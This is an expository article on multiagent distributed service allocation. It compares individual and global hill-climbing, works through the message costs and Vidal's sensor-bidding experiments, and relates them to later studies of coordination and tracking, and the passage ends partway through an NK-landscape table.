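# Individual and global hill-climbing in distributed service allocation, and what each costs in messages

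## The service allocation problem, and individual and global hill-climbing

Distributed service allocation is a problem in multiagent systems, which are groups of programs or machines that each make their own decisions. Some agents can each provide one service at a time, and others benefit from those services. The group has to decide who provides what to maximize the total benefit minus the costs, even though no agent sees the whole situation. Agents learn about each other mostly through messages, which take time, energy or bandwidth.

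Hill-climbing is a natural way to look for a good arrangement. It starts from any arrangement and makes one small improvement at a time until none is left. In individual hill-climbing, an agent makes a change whenever it helps that agent, which the agent can often judge without asking anyone. In global hill-climbing, an agent makes a change only when it helps the group, so it has to find out how the change would affect everyone else. How many messages that takes, and whether the result is worth them, varies considerably from case to case.

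### Servers, consumers and the total

Vidal (2003) formalized the problem in *A Method for Solving Distributed Service Allocation Problems*. Each service agent, or server, provides at most one of the services it can offer. Consumers benefit from services but provide none. Services do not run out. In Vidal's example, a server puts up a website about cats, which benefits every consumer interested in cats, however many there are, and no others. Running a service costs the server something, so some servers may do best to provide no service.

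An allocation is a list saying which state every server is in. Each agent has a utility function, which gives a number for every allocation: how good that allocation is for that agent. The global utility of an allocation $a$ is the sum of all these numbers,

$$GU(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(a)$$

where $U_i(a)$ is the utility of agent $i$ and the $n$ agents are all the servers and consumers together. The task is to find the allocation that makes this sum largest. Since the utilities simply add up, the best allocation for the group can leave some consumer with nothing. The agents are cooperative in the sense that a designer chose their utility functions with the group in mind, and none of them misreports its own.

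Trying every allocation works only for small groups. Twenty servers with four states each have $4^{20}$ allocations, more than a trillion. Hill-climbing evaluates far fewer because it compares the current allocation only with its neighbouring allocations, those that differ from it in the state of exactly one agent. With twenty four-state servers, each allocation has 60 neighbours. The search can be pictured as a walk uphill on the utility landscape, where each allocation is a place whose height is its global utility and paths connect neighbouring allocations.

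Whether hill-climbing is guaranteed to reach the best allocation depends on which allocations count as neighbours. Vidal contrasts service allocation with task allocation, in which agents divide a set of tasks among themselves. In task allocation, some types of contract let the group move from any allocation to any other in one step, so hill-climbing is bound to reach the best allocation eventually. There is no such guarantee when only one server changes at a time.

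### Two rules for making a change

Under individual hill-climbing, an agent makes a change whenever the change raises its own utility. In Vidal's version, the consumers initiate the changes. A consumer picks a server at random, and the server switches to another state if that state would give the consumer more utility. Formally, consumer $c$ moves the group from $a$ to $a'$ when $U_c(a') > U_c(a)$, regardless of how the change affects other agents' utility.

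Under global hill-climbing, an agent makes a change only if the change raises global utility, $GU(a') > GU(a)$. To check this by itself, an agent would need to know the states of all the servers and the utility functions of all the other agents.

Vidal (2004), in *The Effects of Cooperation on Multiagent Search in Task-Oriented Domains*, describes the difference more generally. Each agent has a set of things it can see, a set it can change and a set its utility depends on, and these sets need not match. An individual hill-climber needs to see only what its own utility depends on, while a global hill-climber must see, or be told about, everything that any agent's utility depends on. Designers who use individual hill-climbing hope that total utility will rise as each agent raises its own, but Vidal finds that this approach usually leads to sub-optimal states.

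Global hill-climbing always stops, because every change raises the total utility, so the group can never return to an earlier allocation, and there are only finitely many allocations. It stops at a local optimum, an allocation whose global utility no single agent's change can raise. A local optimum may tie with a neighbouring allocation, as may a "local peak" in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (Kaznatcheev, 2026), a mathematical study of how long such climbs take. Requiring every change to raise the total is slightly stricter than Vidal's 2003 rule, which also allows changes that leave the total the same. Under that rule, a group could in principle move between equally good allocations forever.

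The individual rule offers no such guarantee, and one server is enough to show it.

### Three small examples

Suppose a server can offer service X or service Y at no cost, and there are three consumers. The first values X at 3 and has no use for Y. The other two each value Y at 2 and have no use for X. Offering X therefore yields a total value of 3, and offering Y yields 4.

Suppose the server offers Y. Under the individual rule, the first consumer has the server switch to X on its turn, which raises its own utility from 0 to 3 but lowers the total from 4 to 3. When one of the other two gets a turn, it switches the server back, and the switching never ends. If each turn falls to one of the three consumers at random, the server spends two thirds of its time on Y and one third on X, for an average total of about 3.67. Under the global rule, the server stays on Y if it starts there, and if it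 starts on X, it switches to Y once and stays.

The next example has two servers. Each one that offers X yields 3, for a consumer who likes X. Both offering Y together yield 10, for a consumer who needs two of them at once, and a lone Y is worth nothing. (Real cases of this kind exist: it takes at least two sensors to fix the position of a target.)

| First server | Second server | Global utility |
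|---|---|---|
| X | X | 6 |
| X | Y | 3 |
| Y | X | 3 |
| Y | Y | 10 |

At (X, X) either server could switch to Y, but the total would fall from 6 to 3, so under the global rule neither does. The group stays at 6, although two changes would bring it to 10. More messages would not help, because the first change would break the rule even if both servers knew the whole table. They would need a step in which both change together. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2016) surveys algorithms that allow such joint steps. In that field, (X, X) is called 1-optimal, because no single agent can improve it, but it is not 2-optimal.

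Individual climbing does worse here. Even if the group starts at (Y, Y), the consumer who likes X gains 3 by switching one server, and the total falls from 10 to 3. The other consumer may switch that server back, perhaps repeatedly. Eventually, though, the consumer who likes X switches the second server before the other can switch the first one back. Both servers then offer X, and neither consumer can gain by changing a single server. So individual climbing ends at a total of 6 wherever it starts. Global climbing stays at 10 if it starts at (Y, Y), and also reaches 10 from (X, Y) if the agents take the largest gain available.

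The last example returns to the single server with three consumers, but now the server chooses which service to offer. The consumers tell it what each service is worth to them, and it picks the one with the highest total. Vidal calls this a bidding protocol. But only the first consumer's message arrives, so X appears to be worth 3 and Y nothing. The server offers X and stays there, though two more messages would show that Y is worth 4. The total stays at 3, below the 3.67 that the endless switching averaged.

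Neither of the two missing messages has any value by itself. Vidal's textbook *Fundamentals of Multiagent Systems* (2006) defines the value of a piece of information as the utility an agent gets by acting on it, minus the utility it would have got by acting on its old belief. If only one of the messages arrives, the server compares 3 for X with 2 for Y and stays put, so the message's value is zero. If both arrive, the server moves and the gain is 1. Agents that evaluated each message separately would therefore send neither.

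### Local optima and stable states

The two servers at (X, X) and the under-informed server at X have stopped below the best total for different reasons. (X, X) is a true local optimum, and the two servers would stay there even with full information. The under-informed server is only in a stable state, an allocation in which no agent would make a change given its own aim and what it knows. It would move if it received the two missing messages. Extra messages therefore help the under-informed server but not the two at (X, X), because escaping a local optimum requires larger steps or a different starting point.

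Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, give a game-theoretic condition under which the two notions coincide. If all agents in effect maximise the same function, the allocations from which none of them would gain by moving alone are exactly the local maxima of that function. This assumes that each agent can tell what its best move is. In the quarrel over the single server, the agents have no common aim, and no state is stable. The under-informed server has the right aim but lacks the information to tell which move is best.

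Team theory studies decision-makers who share a payoff but not their information. It has a concept similar to the stable state, called person-by-person optimality. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) defines a set of strategies as person-by-person optimal when no decision-maker can gain by deviating alone, given the information it has. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) notes that the best strategies for the team always have this property. However, strategies with this property are not always the best for the team, and (X, X) is a counterexample.

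An agent that has stopped usually cannot tell which situation it is in. Vidal's textbook discusses this for constraint problems, in which agents try to minimise the number of broken constraints and can get stuck in a local minimum. To confirm a local minimum, every agent has to broadcast that it can find no improvement, and the broadcasts need annotations proving that all the agents were looking at the same overall state when they sent them. A test that needs less communication is for an agent to check that neither it nor any of its direct neighbours can improve matters. Vidal calls this state a quasi-local minimum. It may not be a true local minimum, because agents further away may still be able to make an improvement.

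All of this assumes that agents take turns. If several change at once, each calculating its change as if the others stayed put, even global climbing loses its guarantee. Suppose the two servers are at (X, Y), where the total is 3. The first calculates that joining its partner on Y would give a total of 10, and the second calculates that joining its partner on X would give 6. Both switch, which puts them at (Y, X) with a total of 3 again, and the same thing happens next time. Bläsius, Laupichler and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic Traffic Assignment*, describe the same problem among travellers who save by sharing a road but keep switching past each other. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that two agents with a common, randomly drawn objective and enough options each will, with high probability, fall into a two-step cycle if they always respond at the same moment. With three or more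 agents, their simulations mostly settle. Taking turns avoids these cycles, but the agents then have to coordinate on an order.

### Counting messages

Let $n$ be the number of agents, counting both servers and consumers. The individual rule uses one message per step, a request from a consumer to the server it has picked. This assumes that the consumer can tell how the change would affect it and that the server complies without replying.

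The global rule requires more messages, and how many more depends on how the agents organise it. In one arrangement, every agent reports to every other agent in each round, which takes $n(n-1)$ messages. A round is one cycle in which agents exchange messages and may then change state. In another arrangement, an agent considering a change sends the proposal to the $n-1$ others, and each replies with its marginal utility, the amount by which its own utility would rise or fall if only that server changed. The proposing agent adds these replies to its own gain or loss and makes the change if the sum is positive. This takes $2(n-1)$ messages per proposal, whether or not the change is made.

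| Arrangement | Messages | n = 4 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer sends a request to one server | 1 per step | 1 | 1 |
| One agent polls all the others | 2(n − 1) per proposal | 6 | 58 |
| All agents report to all others | n(n − 1) per round | 12 | 870 |

The polling figure is somewhat low. It works for the single server, whose consumers know what X and Y are worth to them. With two servers, a consumer that needs a pair can't work out the value of a switch to Y without knowing what the other server is doing. Vidal makes this point about bidding. A consumer that wants to work out its marginal utility still needs the states of all the other servers, so a complete version of the protocol takes as much communication as global hill-climbing. Agents reduce communication by using messages from only some of the others, but they then risk ending up like the under-informed server.

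Checking that no improvement is left also takes many messages. Suppose ten servers with four states each serve twenty consumers. The current allocation has 30 neighbouring allocations, and polling the agents separately about each takes 30 × 58 = 1,740 messages, even if nothing should change. An agent could ask about several changes in one message, but that message would be longer. Sending fewer messages can make them much larger. Among the methods that Fioretto and colleagues compare, one that always finds the best allocation sends a number of messages proportional to the number of agents, but the size of the largest message can grow exponentially with how interdependent the agents' choices are. Some simple local-search methods send only small messages, and the number of those grows with rounds times agents times neighbours per agent. If all agents are neighbours of one another, that is again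 $n(n-1)$ messages per round.

The number of transmissions also depends on the hardware. Rossi and Pavone (2014), in *On the fundamental limitations of performance for distributed decision-making in robotic networks*, distinguish individually addressed messages from local broadcasts, in which one transmission reaches all of an agent's neighbours. If each broadcast reaches the whole group, a full round of reports takes $n$ transmissions instead of $n(n-1)$. Underwater vehicles generally cannot broadcast this way because they rely on directional antennas. Rossi and Pavone calculate that, at 18 watts per link, each vehicle in a group of about 50 would need 900 watts to communicate with all the others, while the motors of a comparable vehicle draw 100 watts at cruising speed. Battery life is therefore one consideration in choosing between the two rules for such vehicles.

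The message count includes the whole search, along with any messages agents send after they have settled. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023), which studies how processes can reach agreement when some are faulty, counts messages the same way.

### Cost per step and number of steps

A rule that uses few messages per step can still use many in total. When the consumers compete for the single server and take turns at random, they send a request in four turns out of nine on average, and they never stop. A single poll by the server would resolve the conflict permanently with six messages, so after about fourteen turns the consumers have sent more messages than the poll would have needed. For this reason, current work on distributed constraint problems reports steps and messages separately. *Dynamic Conflict Clustering with Lightweight Learning and Strategic Repair* (2026) gives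 both the number of repairs and the number of messages. It uses medians for both because a few difficult runs can produce enormous values.

Global hill-climbing always stops, but it can take a long time. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) distinguishes two ways local search can fail. The familiar one is getting stuck on a peak that is not the highest. The other is taking exponentially many steps to reach any peak, which can happen even when there is only one. Smooth landscapes, where each agent has a best state that does not depend on the others, are easy to climb. If every server in such a landscape has two states, each changes at most once, so thirty servers need at most thirty changes.

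Hill-climbing can be very slow even when each agent is connected to only a few others. *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints* (2025) constructs landscapes on $6m$ two-state variables, each linked to at most three others, in which a search that always takes the largest available gain can need $7(2^m - 1)$ steps to reach the only local optimum. For 60 variables that is 7,161 steps, and for 120 it is more than seven million. If the 60 variables were servers that polled one another, at 118 messages a poll, the climb would take 844,998 messages even if the first change polled at each step were always the right one.

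Mathematicians constructed these worst cases deliberately, and Kaznatcheev remarks that local search often works in practice. One explanation Kaznatcheev offers is that in some problems the agents depend on one another only through a few agents. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ agents are hubs, so that once their states are fixed, every other agent has a best state that does not depend on the rest. With two states per agent, a search that always takes the largest gain then needs at most $2^{2k}(n-k+1)$ steps. For 60 agents, the bound is 240 steps with one hub and 57,344 with five.

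## Sensors that must choose which targets to watch

Vidal introduced the comparison between the two rules with a field of sensors as the main example. Each sensor is fixed in place and can look in one of three directions or switch off. Each direction covers a 120-degree sector, and the sensor sees everything in it up to a certain distance (three feet in the paper's illustration). Targets move around the field, and at least two sensors must look at a target at the same time to locate it. Looking uses energy, and the group should track all the targets while using as little of it as possible.

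The sensors are the servers, with one service for each sector, and the targets are the consumers. Since a real target is unlikely to ask to be watched, it helps to think of the consumer as a program responsible for that target. In the general approach Vidal formalizes, a designer assigns each resource that needs saving to one agent and each goal to another. The designer then looks for a way to coordinate the agents so that those pursuing their own utility also serve the group.

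### The two utility functions

A sensor's utility depends only on whether it is on:

$$U_s(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is off} \\ -K_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A target's utility depends on $m$, the number of sensors that see it. An unseen target gets 0. In Vidal's formula, a target seen by one sensor gets $K_2$, and a target seen by more than one gets $K_2 + m - 2$. $K_1$ is the utility lost by running a sensor, and $K_2$ is the value of having a target in view.

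By this formula, the first sensor on a target adds $K_2$, the second adds nothing, and each later one adds 1. That contradicts the description of the problem, in which one sensor cannot locate a target but two can. The case $m = 1$ is probably a misprint for $m = 2$, with no reward for a single sensor, since the expression for larger numbers also gives $K_2$ when $m$ is 2. The formula as printed (the printed utility) and the version with $m = 2$ (the pair utility) lead to quite different searches.

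| Sensors watching a target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed utility | 0 | K₂ | K₂ | K₂ + 1 | K₂ + 2 |
| Pair utility | 0 | 0 | K₂ | K₂ + 1 | K₂ + 2 |

### What the agents need to know under each rule

Under individual hill-climbing, a target has a randomly chosen sensor turn to face it if this raises the target's own utility. The calculation uses which of the sensor's sectors the target is in and how many sensors are already watching it. It leaves out other targets, and it leaves out energy because $K_1$ does not appear in the target's utility. If $K_1$ is 1.5, a target with two watchers will have a third sensor switch on, which raises the target's utility by 1 but lowers the group's by 0.5. Two targets in different sectors of the same sensor may turn it back and forth forever, like the consumers who compete for a single server.

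The rule can also stall. Under the printed utility, a second watcher adds nothing for a target that already has one, so the target never requests it. Under the pair utility, a target with no watchers never requests any, because the first would add nothing. Either way, a target gets its two sensors only if one of them already faces it for some other reason.

Global hill-climbing requires more information: the other sensors' states, the targets' positions and the targets' utility functions. If the sensors know the positions and utility functions in advance, they only need to send one another their states, because each target has only one state and doesn't need to send it. Seven sensors would send 7 × 6 = 42 individually addressed messages a round, or seven broadcasts.

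This rule can also get stuck under the pair utility. When all the sensors are off, switching one on subtracts $K_1$ from the total and adds nothing, because no target would have two watchers. The group therefore stays at a total of zero, however valuable the targets are.

Vidal proposes the bidding protocol as a way to align the agents' decisions with the group's interest using less communication. Each target bids what it would gain if the sensor turned to the target's best sector, and the sensor picks the sector with the highest total bid. The protocol simplifies the contract net, an older protocol in which agents bid only after receiving a request.

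With bids, a sensor doesn't need to know the targets' utility functions, but the targets still need the sensors' states to work out their bids. Under the printed utility, a sensor is worth $K_2$ to a target that nobody watches, nothing to a target with one other watcher, and 1 to a target with two. In a group of seven sensors and seven targets, each round takes 49 reports from sensors to targets and then 49 bids. These 98 messages are more than twice the 42 that are enough when the sensors already know the positions and utility functions.

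### Can bidding lower the total?

Vidal gives two answers to whether the protocol can lower global utility, each correct under different conditions. When introducing the protocol, Vidal argues that it never can, because the sensor picks the state that is best for itself and all the targets together, and the other sensors' utilities stay the same. In a later passage on search time, Vidal writes that individual climbing and bidding can both take steps that lower global utility.

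Suppose that only sensor $s$ is about to move. Let $b_c(x)$ be target $c$'s utility when $s$ is in state $x$ minus its utility when $s$ is off, with all the other sensors as they are. For each sector, the sensor adds up the bids and subtracts its running cost:

$$\sum_{c} b_c(x) - K_1$$

The off state scores zero. Since no other sensor's utility depends on what $s$ does, the score of state $x$ is the global utility with $s$ in state $x$ minus the global utility with $s$ off. The state with the highest score therefore gives the highest global utility. Because the current state is one of the candidates, choosing the highest-scoring state cannot lower the global utility.

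The argument holds only if every affected target bids, the bids are up to date and measured from the same baseline, and the other sensors stay put until the move is over. Vidal's wording suggests instead that a target bids what it would gain compared with the present, so a target that already has the coverage it needs bids zero. If a sensor is the only one watching two targets, and a third target in another sector has no watcher, the first two bid zero and the third bids $K_2$. The sensor therefore turns to the third target, and under the printed utility the total falls by $K_2$. Targets can avoid this by also reporting what they would lose if the sensor turned away.

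Even with correct bids, simultaneous moves can lower the total. Under the printed utility with $K_1 = 1.5$ and $K_2 = 2$, the total is 0 when two sensors can both see a single target and both are off. Each sensor receives a bid of 2, subtracts its cost of 1.5 and calculates a gain of 0.5, so both switch on. The target's utility is still 2, but the sensors' combined cost is 3, so the total falls to −1. In the next round, each sensor calculates that switching off would save 1.5 without reducing the target's utility, because the other sensor is watching. Both switch off, and the cycle repeats.

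If the sensors take turns, the first one switches on and the total rises to 0.5. The target's bid to the second sensor then drops to zero, so the second stays off. But if messages are slow, the second sensor may act on a bid that the target sent before the first switched on, and the total again ends up at −1.

### The threshold between three and five contacts

Vidal tested the bidding protocol in a simulator with seven sensors and seven stationary targets, all placed at random on a two-dimensional grid. Each sensor had to watch one of three sectors and could not switch off, so there were 3⁷ = 2,187 possible allocations, few enough for Vidal to find the best one by checking them all. Each target periodically sent a bid to a fixed number of its nearest sensors for them to turn towards it. Each sensor periodically counted its bids and turned to the sector with the most. The agents were not synchronized,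 so a sensor sometimes had to decide before all its bids had arrived.

Vidal varied the number of sensors that each target contacted from one to seven. For each number, Vidal generated 100 random placements, ran the protocol ten times on each, and divided the utility the protocol reached by the best possible utility.

| Sensors contacted by each target | Bids per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | Almost always stays at a very low utility |
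| 4 | 28 | Final utilities vary widely from placement to placement |
| 5 | 35 | Reaches the best allocation 98% of the time |

A round takes 49 bids if every target contacts every sensor. With 35 bids, the group still nearly always finds the best allocation, but with 21 it does badly. Vidal calls this change a phase transition. In Vidal's account, each agent climbs its own utility landscape, and communication makes that landscape more like the group's. Below a certain amount of communication, the agents behave almost randomly, but above it the two landscapes are similar enough for selfish choices to lead to the global optimum.

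The experiment supports less than this because Vidal ran only the bidding protocol. The paper sets up the comparison but has no results for individual or global climbing. Vidal also set every bid to the same fixed amount instead of the marginal utility that the protocol calls for, so a target with six watchers bid as much for another sensor as a target with none. Each sensor just counted the targets in each sector that had contacted it. Its choice did not depend on what the other sensors were doing, so the simulation could not produce the cycles that simultaneous moves can cause when bids are marginal utilities.

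Counting targets is a good rule for some values of $K_2$ and a poor one for others, and Vidal does not report which value the simulation used. If every target contacts every sensor that can see it, counting leads the sensors to maximise the number of sightings, where a sighting is one sensor seeing one target. Under the printed utility with $K_2 = 2$, the targets' total utility is the number of sightings plus the number of targets that exactly one sensor sees, so maximising sightings is nearly right. With a larger $K_2$, it matters more that every target has at least one sensor watching it, and counting can perform badly.

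$K_1$, the cost of running a sensor, is also missing. Since all the sensors are always on, it cannot change which allocation is best, but it does change the ratio of the utility reached to the best possible. Suppose the targets' utilities add up to 17 in the allocation reached and 20 in the best one. If $K_1$ is 0, the ratio is 0.85. If $K_1$ is 1, the seven sensors subtract 7 from both numbers and the ratio is 10/13, or about 0.77. If $K_1$ is 2, it is 0.5. The 98% figure is unaffected, because a group at the best allocation has a ratio of 1 whatever $K_1$ is. It is harder to judge how low the "very low" utilities with three contacts are.

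The tests also used only one problem size. A phase transition in the usual sense gets sharper as a system grows, so checking for one requires several sizes. We also can't tell from seven sensors whether a group of seventy would need five contacts per target, fifty, or something in between.

The jump is surprisingly steep. If the sensors' mistakes were independent and each sensor had one right choice, each would have to be right about 99.7% of the time for the whole group to be right 98% of the time. With five contacts, the average sensor still misses two targets out of seven. Perhaps most of the missing bids did not matter, because they would have come from targets too far away to see. In that case the threshold mainly reflects how far the sensors could see, which the paper does not give for the simulation. Vidal also estimates how many local optima the sensor problem has, but that estimate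 concerns global climbing and cannot explain the threshold.

### When every target contacts every sensor

Vidal points out that sensors can choose poorly even with full communication. Suppose there are eight sensors and eight targets, with seven targets in a cluster and one elsewhere on the field. Every sensor gets seven bids for the cluster and one for the stray target, so all eight sensors turn to the cluster. Vidal suggests that six sensors on the cluster and two on the stray would be better.

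Whether that is true depends on the utility function. The table gives the targets' total utility with $K_2 = 20$, assuming every sensor can reach both groups. Running costs are the same in every row.

| Sensors on the cluster | Sensors on the stray | Printed utility | Pair utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 182 | 182 |
| 7 | 1 | 195 | 175 |
| 6 | 2 | 188 | 188 |

Vidal's suggestion is never the best split under the printed utility. One sensor on the stray target always beats two, because a second sensor adds nothing there but would add 1 for each of the seven targets in the cluster. The pair utility fits the example much better, because it makes six and two the best split whenever $K_2$ is more than 14. This is one more reason to think the printed formula contains a mistake.

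The cause of the problem also differs between the two utilities. Under the printed utility, the cause is the fixed bids. With marginal bids, each target in the cluster would offer the eighth sensor only 1, for a total of 7, while the stray would offer 20. One sensor would turn, the others would stay where they were, and the total would rise to 195. Under the pair utility, marginal bids do not help. The stray target gains nothing from a single sensor and bids zero, so the group stays at a local optimum of 182 and can reach 188 only if two sensors turn together.

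Marginal bids work badly if all the sensors move at once. Under the printed utility, each of the eight sensors would compare 20 with 7, and all eight would turn to the stray target, reducing the total from 182 to 26. In the next round, the seven targets in the cluster would bid 20 each, and all the sensors would turn back. Fixed bids avoid this only because they don't depend on what the other sensors are doing.

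Sending fewer messages can even give a better result. Suppose six of the sensors are near the cluster, the other two are near the stray target, and each target contacts its six nearest sensors. The two sensors near the stray receive bids only from it and turn to face it. The other six receive bids from all seven targets in the cluster, and some also receive them from the stray, but all six stay on the cluster. The group reaches 188 with 48 bids a round, while full communication takes 64 bids and ends at 182. So with fixed bids, restricting each target to nearby sensors saves messages and also keeps the bids from a large group of distant targets from outweighing the bid from a single nearby one.

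### How many contacts, and which ones

Several later studies vary how many others each agent can communicate with, but none repeats Vidal's experiment. Kirkpatrick and Schneider's *How Smart Does an Agent Need to Be?* uses the most similar hardware. It simulates 100 to 400 radars that also have three 120-degree sectors, with one active at a time. A target needs at least three radars in contact with one another. Each radar chooses one target to track and knows which targets its immediate neighbours are tracking.

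These radars used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a change for the worse. A radar considered switching to another target and did so if the switch improved the group's score. If the switch made the score worse by $\Delta$, the radar still made it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The group can therefore escape local optima, which neither of Vidal's hill-climbing rules allows. The method requires messages because a radar has to inform its neighbours whenever it switches. When Kirkpatrick and Schneider cut the number of attempted switches by a factor of 1,000, coverage hardly changed and each radar exchanged 10 to 12 messages per time step. With a 10,000-fold cut, each radar needed only one or two messages per time step, and coverage fell slightly.

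Kirkpatrick and Schneider also looked for a phase boundary, but in three dimensions: the number of other radars each radar can communicate with, the number of radars in range of a target, and the number of targets per radar. They varied the first by changing the communication range, which gave averages such as 2.8, 3.86 and 6.16 neighbours. With 100 radars and 10 targets, they could cut the search effort by a factor of a million and lose only a little coverage. With 20 targets, coverage fell much sooner. They conclude that the region where a group quickly finds good solutions shrinks as the agents get simpler and have less time and bandwidth. If that also holds for Vidal's sensors, "five contacts" is one point on a boundary that moves with the number of targets and the sensing range.

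Sudden changes also appear when researchers vary something other than the number of contacts. *Information-driven phase changes in multi-agent coordination* (2003) reports that a group's performance can collapse suddenly when its agents make decisions too quickly relative to the delays in their messages. *Distributed stochastic search and distributed breakout*, a study of scheduling in sensor networks, finds threshold behaviour in one of the two search methods it tests. A threshold in Vidal's simulation is therefore plausible, although we can infer little from its position about other groups.

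In current work, the benefit of extra contacts is more gradual. *Optimistic Distributed Submodular Coordination with Applications to Multi-Target Tracking with Multiple Robots* (Sharma, Navsalkar and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 robots following 16 targets and 50 robots following 40, with some targets evading the robots. Each robot exchanges messages with its $k$ nearest teammates and values each possible movement by how much it would add to what those teammates are doing, which is a marginal utility in Vidal's sense. All the robots move at the same time. Each draws its movement at random, rather than taking whatever looks best at that moment, as the two sensors do when they switch on together. The probabilities shift towards movements that did well in earlier rounds and that the robot predicts will do well next.

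With no contacts, the robots did worse than with an older method in which they choose one after another. With one contact each, the group of 20 did better than that method, and the group of 50 did about equally well. Five contacts reduced the average distance between a target and its nearest robot to 22.5 metres for the group of 20 and 26.3 metres for the group of 50. Ten reduced it to 16.6 and 19.1 metres, and more than about ten helped little. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to distance, since a robot more than 150 metres from a target contributes nothing to tracking it. If the robots were spread evenly, about five would be in range of any one target in both groups. The useful number of contacts was also about the same in both, so in this case it did not grow in proportion to group size.

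Sharma and colleagues also compared their method with a stronger sequential one, in which the robots use the same learning and predictions but still choose one after another. They emphasise that their method uses fewer messages per round, but its rounds are much shorter, so it uses more than twice as many messages over a two-minute run. The table compares the two on a slow radio link, with five contacts per robot for their simultaneous method.

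| | 20 robots, sequential | 20 robots, simultaneous | 50 robots, sequential | 50 robots, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per round | 190 | 100 | 1,225 | 250 |
| Seconds between rounds | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Messages in two minutes | 19,000 | 40,000 | about 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Average distance to a target | 30.9 m | 22.5 m | 43.4 m | 26.3 m |

The sequential robots are slow because each waits for the ones before it. A faster link hardly helps, since most of the waiting is a fixed delay at every hand-off. Taking turns prevents the cycles that simultaneous moves can cause, but when targets are moving, it also makes the robots act on old positions.

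Xu and Tzoumas (2026), in *Self-Configurable Mesh-Networks for Scalable Distributed Submodular Bandit Optimization*, studied fixed cameras, which are closer to Vidal's sensors. Each camera chose one of 16 directions, and the group tried to cover as much ground as possible. In one test, 50 cameras had 300 seconds, and each could listen to zero to five others. The time a camera needed to evaluate a choice mattered a good deal.

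| Others each camera listens to | Coverage, 0.01 s per evaluation | Coverage, 0.09 s per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 1 | 58.3% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 51.7% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 59.1% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 59.1% | 50.0% |

When evaluation is fast, the first contact adds about 11 percentage points of coverage and the next four together add less than one. When it is slow, each contact after the first reduces coverage or leaves it about the same, because a camera with more contacts has more to calculate and completes fewer rounds. By Xu and Tzoumas's timing formula, a camera completes 625 rounds in 300 seconds with one contact and 250 with five. If every camera uses all its contacts, the group sends 31,250 messages with one contact per camera and 62,500 with five, but covers less with five.

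Neither of these studies shows anything like the jump between three and five contacts. One likely reason is that each of Vidal's sensors ignores targets that do not contact it, whereas a robot that misses a teammate's message can still observe the targets. At worst, the robot follows a target that the teammate is already following.

The utilities also differ. Those of the robots and cameras have diminishing returns, so an extra agent never adds more to a larger team than it would to a smaller one. For such utilities, Sharma and colleagues prove a minimum for the group's result, apart from an error that shrinks over time if the robots' predictions are good enough. The minimum depends on a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agents' contributions can overlap. The group gets at least $1/(1+\kappa)$ of the best possible total if every robot hears from all the others, and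 at least $1-\kappa$ if none hears from any other. These fractions are two thirds and one half when $\kappa = 0.5$, and one half and zero when $\kappa = 1$. Vidal's targets have no such guarantee under either version of their utility, because a third sensor adds more than the second in the printed version, and the second adds more than the first in the pair version.

The choice of contacts can matter as much as their number. Vidal's targets always contact the nearest sensors, and Xu and Tzoumas show how that can fail. They placed eight cameras along the edges of four street blocks and let each camera listen to only one other. The most useful camera to listen to was the one on the opposite side of the same block, since the two could cover the same ground, but for some cameras the nearest one was on the next block. Cameras that always listened to the nearest one covered 56.5% of the area on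 average. Cameras that picked one at random each round covered 64.5%, because they sometimes picked the most useful one. Cameras that learned from experience which one to listen to covered 71.9%, and they settled at 77.25% after about 1,800 rounds. All three groups used the same number of messages.

*Distributed Equilibrium-Seeking in Target Coverage Games via Self-Configurable Networks under Limited Communication* (Bhargav, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to targets that an attacker keeps moving to escape coverage. The sensors tell one another which targets they cover, and no agent bids on a target's behalf. Each sensor learns where to point and which others to listen to, within a limit on how many it can hear. A fixed best allocation may not exist, because the attacker can respond to any arrangement the sensors settle on. Bhargav and colleagues therefore look for an approximate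 equilibrium, a pair of randomised strategies from which neither side could gain more than a small amount by switching.

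## Random landscapes: how many local optima there are, and what grouping agents does

Global hill-climbing stops at the first local optimum it reaches, so its result depends on how many local optima there are and how good they are. Counting them in a real problem means checking every allocation, so researchers often use random landscapes instead. There, probability theory gives the average number of local optima, and researchers can choose how much the agents depend on one another. They usually use the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced in the 1980s to study evolution. Management researchers now use it to study teams and companies.

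### The NK model

An NK landscape has $N$ elements, each in one of two states. An element can stand for a server with two services to choose from. It makes a contribution to the group's score, and that contribution depends on its own state and the states of $K$ other elements. In the version that Fontanari (2015), in *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning*, uses, the elements form a ring and each depends on the next $K$:

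$$\Phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i(x_i, x_{i+1}, \ldots, x_{i+K})$$

Here $x_i$ is the state of element $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its contribution. Each combination of the $K+1$ states gives $\phi_i$ a random value between 0 and 1, so with $K = 2$ each element has a table of eight random numbers. The score $\Phi$ is the average contribution. It serves as global utility, since dividing the sum by $N$ doesn't change which arrangement is best. There are no separate consumers.

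With $K = 0$, each element has one state that is better whatever the others do, so the landscape has a single peak. With $K = N-1$, changing one element redraws every contribution, so the scores of neighbouring arrangements are uncorrelated. For values of $K$ in between, the correlation between neighbouring scores is $1 - (K+1)/N$. Reia, Herrmann and Fontanari (2016), in *Impact of centrality on cooperative processes*, counted the peaks in 100 random landscapes for each of three values of $K$, all with $N = 16$. The last row of the table comes from a formula.

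| K (N = 16) | Average number of peaks | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
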